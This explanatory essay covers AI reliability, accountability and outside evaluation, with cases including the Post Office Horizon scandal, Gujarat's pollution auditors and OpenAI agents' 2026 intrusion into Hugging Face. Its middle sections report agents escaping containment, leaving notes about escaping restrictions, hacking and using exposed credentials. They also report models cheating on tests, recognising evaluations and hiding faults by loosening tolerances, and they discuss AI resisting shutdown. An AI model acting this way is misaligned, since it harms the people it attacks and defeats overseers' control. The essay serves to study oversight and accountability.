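Measuring what a model can do is also difficult. METR, a non-profit, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. In June 2026 it published three different results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and warned that they were not robust. A buyer who saw only one of them might have taken it for a fixed property of the model. A success rate of one in two takes far fewer trials to establish than the rates that matter for safety. If experienced testers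 can't settle the easier figure, nobody should expect a test to settle whether a model fails once in a million uses.

### Where a record is within reach

A track record can justify reliance on AI where cases are frequent and similar, and somebody soon learns whether the system was right. For example, a bank learns of its fraud model's mistakes when customers complain about blocked payments or report stolen money. A track record is even easier to build when a system can run faster than its users need. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received only one input a day, and each test took a tenth of a second, engineers could test it to their extreme standard in about 16 months. At that speed, an image classifier could process three million photographs in three and a half days, and if it made no mistakes, its error rate on such photographs would be below one in a million. The hard part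 would be finding three million correctly labelled photographs.

No feasible track record will support a claim that an AI system running a power grid would cope with an emergency that happens once in fifty years, or that a general agent will never do something catastrophic on an unforeseen task. Waiting for a failure is not an acceptable way to find out. Developers can simulate emergencies, but then people are relying on the simulator to be accurate.

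Several kinds of evidence would help. A developer could keep a version of its model unchanged for a few years for customers who need a stable record, as aircraft makers do with their designs. A hospital could run a new model alongside its doctors for some months, recording its advice without using it in decisions. With users' permission, experts could check a random sample of real conversations to estimate how many failures go unreported, rather than guess. This estimate would not depend on whether the model can recognise a test. Companies could also investigate failures and near misses and publish the results, although they would learn less from this than airlines do while AI designs keep changing.

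Another approach is to rely less on any one component. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines for nuclear power, under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed greater reliability had to add separate safety mechanisms. Suppose that an AI agent controlling a chemical process makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 operations, and that a simple cut-off misses one in 10,000 of those mistakes. If their failures are unrelated, an accident will happen once in ten million operations. Showing this by testing the whole plant would take 30 million trials without an accident, while testing the parts separately would take roughly 3,000 trials for the agent and 30,000 for the cut-off. Separate trials would not show whether the two tend to fail together, so engineers would have to make that unlikely through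 the design, for example by giving the cut-off its own temperature sensor and making it unable to receive instructions from the agent.

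## Who answers when an automated system does harm?

Tests miss some failures, and those failures can harm people who had no part in building the system. Faults in Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, affected hundreds of people who ran local branches, and courts convicted many of them over money that had never gone missing.

### Horizon

Subpostmasters run most British post offices as small businesses, under contract to the state-owned Post Office. From 1999 they had to use Fujitsu's Horizon computer system, which recorded every sale and payment and calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. If a count found less, the Post Office told the subpostmaster to pay the shortfall.

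Some shortfalls existed only in the software. In 2015, a subpostmaster at Dalmellington in Scotland recorded an £8,000 delivery of cash to a smaller branch and pressed the key again when the screen did not change. Horizon counted the delivery four times, so £24,000 appeared to be missing. Helpline staff told many callers with unexplained shortfalls that nobody else had the problem. Subpostmasters who could not pay, or who signed accounts they knew were wrong so that they could open the next morning, risked charges of theft, fraud or false accounting, which the Post Office could bring itself.

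Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before using its records as evidence. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended abolishing this rule in 1997, and the courts went back to presuming that a computer was working unless someone produced evidence that it was not. *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, in Solicitors Journal, cites the lawyer Paul Marshall, who traces the change to the mistaken beliefs that operators can see most computer errors and that they cause most of them. The Post Office had argued for the change and began prosecuting on Horizon evidence in the year it took effect.

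An accused subpostmaster could rebut the presumption only with evidence of a fault, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records containing any such evidence. The Post Office knew of bugs that no subpostmaster could have seen, but did not disclose them to the people it was prosecuting.

The presumption is less sensible than it sounds, even for software that is usually right. Suppose that in one year, ten of 10,000 subpostmasters steal from their branches, and bugs create large false shortfalls at ten other branches. The software is right about 99.9 per cent of branches, but half of the subpostmasters it implicates are innocent.

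Solicitors Journal counts over 700 subpostmasters convicted between 2000 and 2015. Flinders writes in *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals* that ministers later set out to overturn about 900 convictions, including those in cases that other prosecutors brought.

Alan Bates and 554 others sued the Post Office over Horizon. The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money resisting subpostmasters' claims about the system, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs had repeatedly caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could alter a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. He called the Post Office's defence of the older version of Horizon "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the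 earth is flat". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and an Act of Parliament cleared most of the remaining convicted subpostmasters in 2024.

A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of what happened to them, and that Post Office employees knew or should have known that Horizon could make mistakes. It left detailed findings on blame for a later volume.

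Taxpayers have answered for the harm Horizon did more than anyone who ran it. The Department for Business & Trade's *Fixed sum appeals and Shortfall Evidence processes to launch for postmasters* puts compensation under just one scheme at over £940 million, for more than 11,000 claimants. Paula Vennells, a former chief executive, lost an honour. The solicitors' regulator has referred Jane MacLeod, the Post Office's former head of legal affairs, to a disciplinary tribunal, but for failing to give oral evidence to the inquiry. A police investigation continues.

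In 2025 the government consulted on changing the presumption. It was still law when Solicitors Journal called for urgent reform after the inquiry's first volume was published, and it is not clear that anything has replaced it since. Bringing back the old rule might not be enough. In 1998, while it was in force, Patricia Owen was convicted of stealing £6,000. She had been using Capture, an earlier Post Office program, and forensic investigators have since found a reasonable likelihood that it caused false shortfalls too.

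Subpostmasters had less control over Horizon than anyone else involved, yet they were the ones who went to prison for its faults. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls someone who takes the blame for a system a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was more at fault than the subpostmasters, but Uber had designed a job that required someone to watch a car drive correctly for hours and then react within seconds.

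### Consequences that do not reach the agent

People decided what to do about the figures Horizon produced, but an AI agent can act on its own figures. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that this creates an "accountability asymmetry". A human operator knows when she acts that she could lose her job, professional reputation or liberty for misconduct. When an AI agent acts, those consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. Engineers may retrain the agent or shut it down afterwards, but it has no career to protect when it chooses what to do.

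He does not claim that people are reliably good, or that the argument depends on whether AI is conscious. Better foresight would not close the gap either. An agent may correctly predict that a change will hide a fault and make the change anyway, because its developers rewarded it for finishing the job.

In his example of the failed physics simulation, the agent could hide a real error by loosening a tolerance. DeBardeleben distinguishes four ways of preventing this or responding to it:

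- Alignment means training the agent so that it is disposed not to hide the error.
- Accountability is what a human scientist in the agent's place would face. She would know that colleagues might discover the change and that her institution could take away her access or her job.
- Liability makes the laboratory or the software's vendor pay for harm. It affects the agent only through the way they set it up.
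- Structural trust rests on the arrangements around the agent. The agent might be able only to propose the change, which someone with separate information would have to approve and could later undo.

A well-aligned agent may still not be accountable, and making a laboratory fully liable for an agent does not guarantee that anything restrains the agent when it acts.

One objection is that nobody holds an autopilot accountable. Regulators and courts deal with the manufacturer and the airline instead, and that seems to work. DeBardeleben partly agrees, since he does not want to make the model a legal person or move blame away from the organisation that deploys it. But he argues that liability mostly applies after the harm, so the organisation has to turn it into controls before the agent acts. Otherwise, the prospect of a lawsuit won't stop the agent from loosening the tolerance.

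The two positions are closer than they look, because a company that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to install an approval step. Liability can therefore produce structural trust when the penalty is large and likely enough to deter. DeBardeleben's argument matters most when the penalty is too small or too unlikely to do so.

The Horizon case fits poorly with the other half of his contrast. The Post Office's managers and lawyers had careers and reputations at stake, which may have made them more determined to defend the software. Having something to lose makes people careful only if they expect to lose more by concealing a mistake than by admitting it.

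### Giving AI systems something to lose

Some legal scholars would address the asymmetry by giving AI systems legal rights. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose that the law should let sufficiently capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm. They mean future systems with their own goals, which may conflict with people's. Under present law, such a system would be property. Because its owner could switch it off or take whatever it had earned, it would have little to gain from cooperating with people and little to lose by attacking them.

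Their argument uses game theory. Suppose people and an AI system each get 3 if they leave each other alone. If only one side attacks, it gets 5 and its victim gets 0, and if both attack, each gets 1. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Now suppose enforceable contracts let them trade, which raises the value of peace to 6 for each. Neither side then gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too, since 1 is more than 0, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

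In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law should treat AI agents as bound by certain legal duties even if they are not legal persons, and that developers should design agents to refuse to break the law. In DeBardeleben's terms this is mainly alignment, with the law specifying what agents should be aligned with, and it would not give agents rights or anything to lose.

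DeBardeleben objects to creating such a stake because an AI system with a strong interest in its own survival might resist being shut down, or hide its defects to keep its authority. Salib and Goldstein can reply that they propose only to deal with systems that already have such interests, not to create them. This is a fair answer for the systems they describe, but the objection still holds against using their proposal to discipline today's agents. Most of these have no lasting interests that a fine could threaten, so somebody would have to build such interests in.

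For a fine to deter a system, the system must also expect to be around to use its property. A pharmacist who expects his shop to close soon has little reason to protect its reputation, and AI models are in a similar position because developers replace them every few months. To make the threat work, a developer would have to promise the model a long working life and make it care about having one, which is what DeBardeleben fears.

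Rights for AI could also protect companies from liability. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that if a robot were a legal person, its maker might leave it liable for harm that it had no money to compensate. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring insurance or keeping the maker liable as well, but then most of the deterrence would again come from the maker's liability.

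### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 lets us see who bore the consequences of an agent's act. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai reconstructed the sequence for Reuters in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, largely from unnamed sources. OpenAI said the report contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

According to these sources, an agent first tried to leave its test environment around 9 July. Earlier, one agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, about escaping OpenAI's restrictions, although the reporters could not establish a link with the attack. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company's own staff and software detected and stopped it. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach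 caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company did not know at the time whose model was responsible.

OpenAI's staff found clues in their logs on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, and OpenAI and Hugging Face first spoke on or around 20 July. By then Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the FBI. OpenAI made its role public the next day.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the activity. Satter and colleagues' sources said that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's announcement. California's lawyers later wrote that OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The first two accounts could both be true if the announcement prompted OpenAI's staff to search their logs. By all three accounts, the victim had noticed and stopped the attack before OpenAI knew that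 its agents were behind it.

On 28 July OpenAI said that its models had also used exposed login details to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. The more capable of the two models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI had never planned to release. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and cut off researchers' access. An outside investigation followed in August. On 16 September OpenAI adopted a policy of disclosing such incidents "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*.

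Deactivating the prototype may have been sensible, but it could not have deterred an agent that was not considering its own future. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Giving them bank accounts would have helped only if they had cared more about the money than about the test. It is also unclear which of the hundreds of agents, all running on copies of a few models, would have owned the account.

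DeBardeleben objects to saying that the model "went rogue", because on the available evidence it was still pursuing the goal OpenAI had given it. OpenAI had told it to look for advanced ways to break into systems, had weakened its tendency to refuse, and had relied on containment that failed. People made each of these decisions and can be asked to explain them.

Hugging Face was in a much better position than the subpostmasters. It had its own records and engineers who could read them, so it could establish what had happened without the cooperation of whoever was responsible. If an agent emptied an ordinary user's bank account, that user would probably be in a position closer to that of the subpostmasters.

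### California's lawsuit

California already had a law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, but it did not cover the attack, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report certain incidents, including a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, but nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, now calls the veto a mistake.

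The Midas Project, a watchdog group, also accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by failing to publish risk assessments it had promised (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had opposed the broader bill in 2024.

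California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September 2026, soon demanded records from OpenAI, and sued the company on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions and obstructed the state's investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

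That figure is higher than the number OpenAI had disclosed publicly, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). But IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that it counts losses of control that the company itself reported, not confirmed attacks on outsiders. OpenAI told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

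The state claims that OpenAI violated California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, including misleading statements about safety. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning an activity that harms or endangers a whole community. Neither claim requires the state to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack to happen. The federal law against hacking is harder to apply because it generally requires someone to have entered a computer intentionally.

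An injunction may be the most important thing Bonta wants. If a judge ordered OpenAI to monitor every test, liability law would put controls in place before the next agent acts, which DeBardeleben thinks it usually fails to do.

The fines are harder to assess. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which would hardly deter a company that raises billions. But courts can count violations differently. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial judge counted a very large number of misleading communications as separate violations. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

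### What the law now covers

American claimants mostly rely on laws much older than AI. To prove negligence, they must show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their injury. Under strict product liability, they need not prove carelessness, but they must show that the product was defective, for instance because its design was unsafe or its warnings were inadequate. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes both kinds of claim and names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant.

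States are suing under the same laws. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over harms it attributes to ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance among the claims. By November, at least eight states were suing the company over its chatbot.

Whether an AI model counts as a product is still disputed. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against the maker of Character.AI, a chatbot app, after the suicide of a 14-year-old user. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

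Newer state laws mainly cover safety practices and reporting rather than compensation. Besides SB 53, KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) lists New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law that requires outside safety auditors.

The European Union's new directive on defective products, adopted in 2024, covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order the maker to hand over evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because the technology is complex. In England, by contrast, the presumption that computers work correctly helped the Post Office avoid proving that Horizon did.

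But the directive would not have helped most of the people discussed here. It lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, damaged property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as a subpostmaster's payments for a false shortfall, and a company such as Hugging Face could not claim under it. The European Commission had proposed a second directive to make fault easier to prove in other claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

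### Would liability change what developers do?

Evidence from medicine suggests that liability can change behaviour, and that it matters who pays. The economists Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod studied American births between 1989 and 2001, when several states changed their malpractice rules. Under the traditional rule, a patient could recover all her damages from any party at fault, often the hospital, even if the doctor was mostly to blame. Complications in childbirth became less common in states that made each party pay only its own share, and more common in states that capped damages for pain and suffering. The finding supports putting liability on whoever can prevent the harm, although software companies may not respond as doctors did.

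Liability is weakest against disasters that a company could not pay for. Suppose that one loss of control in 1,000 would cause $1 trillion in damage, and that the developer is worth $100 billion. The expected damage from each loss of control is $1 billion, but the developer can expect to pay only $100 million of it. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts close this gap by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse. In this example, they would have to add roughly $900 million to each smaller case. Judges and juries would find it very hard to estimate the odds, and companies would dispute their estimates.

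OpenAI's promises since July are weak evidence that liability works. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes OpenAI's plans for more isolated test environments and stronger controls on agents, but the company announced many of the changes before California sued. It may have been responding to embarrassment, fear of lawsuits, or concern about safety. Better evidence would be a difference in conduct between companies that face liability and similar companies that don't, or a company making a real sacrifice after a court ruling, such as delaying a training run.

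The number of reported incidents would be a poor measure, since it could rise either because agents were escaping more often or because developers had started to look. How many incidents developers detected before outsiders did, and how long detection took, would be more informative. In July, OpenAI took nine or ten days to find the clues in its logs, if Satter and colleagues' sources are right about when the agent first tried to escape.

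Liability could also make these figures less reliable, because a company that expects to be sued has a reason to keep fewer records and disclose less. American aviation law reduces this problem by barring official investigators' conclusions about an accident as evidence in damages claims, although the underlying facts can still be presented. A similar rule for AI might encourage companies to cooperate with investigators, but injured people would still need to be able to obtain the logs.

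## Can the people who check AI developers be trusted?

A customer who obtained an AI developer's logs would still need someone to interpret them. The developer's engineers understand the logs best, but they have a stake in what the logs are found to show. An outside auditor may have a stake too, if the developer chose her, pays her and can decide not to rehire her.

The sociologist Susan Shapiro described this problem in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (1987), long before it arose with AI. Licences, procedural rules, inspectors and insurance-like arrangements help keep strangers honest. Shapiro calls these the guardians of impersonal trust, and points out that the guardians are trustees too. An investor who cannot check a company's accounts relies on an auditor, whose work she cannot check either.

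Shapiro argued that guardians can make matters worse. Each new guardian has a position it could abuse, and the protection can encourage the people it covers to perform worse, perhaps because insured clients ask fewer questions. When a guardian fails, people often appoint another to watch over it, which she likened to throwing good money after bad.

American accounting followed this pattern. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning more from advising the company than from auditing it. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. The board found that in 46 per cent of the audits it inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board concentrates on risky audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. The figure is still alarming, but it is known only because the board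 inspects auditors.

In her 2002 Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill said that the question of who guards the guardians has no complete answer. But a chain of checkers can still be useful if the last thing to be judged is easier to judge than the first. A factory's neighbours cannot tell how much dust comes out of its chimney, but if one team measures it, a second team with the same instrument can easily find out whether the first team's reading was honest.

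### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring many industrial plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution and reported it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high readings could expect to lose the client.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants, randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one for comparison. The new system differed in four ways:

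- Plants no longer chose their auditors, because the researchers assigned them at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Engineers from technical colleges went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The engineers also took measurements at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, which is mostly dust and soot, but the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

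Suppose every plant that failed its audit was over the limit. Then 41 of every 100 plants complied, all of them among the 93 that passed. A pass therefore raised the chance that a plant was complying only from 41 per cent to 44 per cent, so the reports that plants paid for gave the regulator almost no information.

Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report an over-limit reading as within the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. This modest effect would move a typical plant from 50th to roughly 42nd place in a ranking of 100 plants from cleanest to dirtiest, but the researchers achieved it without changing the pollution limits.

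Duflo and colleagues found that auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one. The old system's main problem was therefore not that it had attracted dishonest people.

The experiment shows that the whole package worked, but not which parts were responsible. For example, the results don't show whether random assignment would have helped without the repeat measurements. The fixed fee was also higher than most plants had been paying, so auditors could better afford to take real measurements. The bonus for accuracy began only in the second year, but comparing the two years cannot isolate its effect, because by then auditors had also had a year to learn that engineers might repeat their work. In a related experiment, the same economists had the regulator inspect some plants about twice as often, and average pollution hardly changed, so more inspections are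 evidently not enough.

### Testing a model shortly before its release

AI developers' use of outside evaluators has mostly resembled the old system in Gujarat. The developer invites an organisation to test a nearly finished model briefly before release, and sets the terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says such tests help validate the company's safety claims and protect it against blind spots.

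When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI shared the model's unedited reasoning and answered a questionnaire. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. METR still reported detecting more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. OpenAI evidently allowed this unfavorable finding to be published, but readers cannot tell whether it blocked others.

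An evaluator can also refuse to give an opinion. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of the group's assessments, records that it declined to assess Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formally in February 2026. According to Anthropic, Apollo thought it could learn little without much more work because the model so often said that it recognised the tests. This is a small sign of independence, since an evaluator that mainly wanted to please the developer could have reported finding nothing alarming.

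Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses only internally. These risks also depend on the company's conduct, such as whether it monitors everything its agents do. Outsiders can learn about this conduct only from inside the company.

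### Six days at OpenAI

After the attack, OpenAI let in three outsiders, two from the non-profit METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, another non-profit. According to Mother Jones, they initially had two days on site, and later invitations brought the total to six days. In August they reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other.

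Three people reading one message every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would have needed about eight days to read these messages. The investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, and that he lacked good methods for overseeing many agents working together. If the agents doing the analysis also shared blind spots with the agents under investigation, their analysis was less independent than it seemed.

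Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, calls this "not exactly a complete study". That seems fair, but the investigators admitted these weaknesses themselves, unlike Gujarat's auditors. OpenAI decided how long the investigators could stay, so the shortage of time was not their fault.

### What the evaluators asked for

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company with access like that of its employees. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has five:

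1. Evaluators should be independent. No AI company should own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and their payment should not depend on what they find.
2. Each developer should take in several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms. Developers may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect certain critical interests, such as security and privacy.
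4. Developers should not be able to punish evaluators for unflattering results, whether by suing them or by cutting off their funding.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who assess similar risks, and be able to talk to staff in private.

Several signatories run organisations that would gain work from such a policy, which is a reason to check whether the conditions are sensible. The Gujarat results support at least the first condition. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore them when making decisions.

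### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November, the day California sued it, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it will have | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone would notice | Six people inside OpenAI for four months, with training data, test results and selected models | OpenAI selects the staff it may interview |
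| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during that run, transcripts and monitoring records | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site, with selected tests, past transcripts and a handful of models | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
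| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

None of the four has an employee's access, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it looks bad.

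The rules on interviews are stricter. Apollo may suggest people to talk to, but OpenAI draws up the list. If an employee who is not on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report. This would presumably make an employee hesitate to report a manager. Apollo also cannot publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say that it refused.

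Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information", a much broader category than the Forum's letter allows. An even more important restriction is that Transluce cannot publish results about internal models. If it found a model like the unreleased prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack, it could not tell the public, but it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report and can also hear Transluce's complaints.

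OpenAI is not paying Transluce, though it covers the cost of computing and provides equipment and workspace. Goodfire's position is less clear. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks its work looks a lot like a contractor's. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but Goodfire still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI because it might one day sell to it.

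### The critics and OpenAI's answer

Most critics welcome the pilots but say they don't fulfil Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She thinks outsiders need to speak freely with employees, who can point out what the outsiders have missed. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, but its agreement covers only one training run.

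OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, apparently over how they shared information with outside collaborators. All three say the company is retreating from its commitment. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the outside investigators of the attack. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". What the three say about access agrees with Transluce's own description, though recently dismissed employees are not neutral witnesses. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may also make remaining employees more careful about what they tell the assessors.

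OpenAI told NPR that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. OpenAI has reason to be cautious, because any outsider who can read a developer's secrets might leak them. An embedded evaluator is therefore a new risk as well as a safeguard, as Shapiro would have predicted. But that risk better justifies keeping the model's files on OpenAI's own machines than letting OpenAI choose which employees an assessor may interview.

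### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

An honest report achieves little if nobody responds to it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026, containing 1,120 distinct findings about advanced models. The researchers classed 211 of these findings as adverse, meaning that they could indicate a safety hazard by the developers' own published standards, and 179 of those met their criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86 per cent, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. They could trace some effect on government policy for only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case led to binding action.

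This method counts a response only if the company made it public and credited the evaluators' finding, so a developer that quietly fixed the problem would look the same as one that ignored it. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that testing by the American and British government institutes "led to concrete improvements" in its systems. In September 2025, OpenAI gave the example of two security flaws the American institute had found in ChatGPT Agent, which could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it had fixed them within one business day.

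Even if companies silently dealt with half of the 154, 77 of the 179 significant risks, or 43 per cent, would still lack a proper response, and outsiders could not tell which ones. When an airline regulator orders a repair, somebody has to record that it happened. Casper and colleagues want similar procedures for AI, which would require a developer to respond to a finding, fix the problem and let someone verify the repair.

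### What laws and agreements require

Illinois has gone further than most American states by requiring outside safety auditors in SB 315. But Gujarat's compulsory audits were nearly useless before the experiment. An audit law's effect depends on who picks the auditors and who checks their work.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators in assessing catastrophic risks, but does not require them to involve any. It also protects certain employees who report dangers. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and five other companies signed in September 2026, provides for an external auditor but is voluntary. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI presented its embedded assessments as supporting its commitments under the accord.

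The EU's AI Act lets the makers of most high-risk systems assess their own products. Some products that contain AI, including many medical devices, need approval from a "notified body", a private certifier that the maker chooses and pays. This arrangement failed to stop the French company PIP from filling breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. The inspectors announced their visits, so PIP's staff hid the silicone beforehand. The EU has since required unannounced inspections of device makers.

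For the most capable general models, the Act requires developers to evaluate and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code asks them to use independent evaluators in many cases. The European Commission can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do it, and can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The power to appoint experts comes closest to the new system in Gujarat, because the developer does not choose them, but it will matter only if the Commission uses it.

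### Certificates for AI

Most people will never read an evaluator's report, so some researchers want independent bodies to certify developers or their models. A hospital or an insurer could then refuse to deal with a developer without a certificate. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a proposal from AVERI, an institute that Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched in January 2026. The proposal sets out four levels of assurance, from a short audit of a particular system to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A buyer could see how thorough an audit was as well as whether the developer passed.

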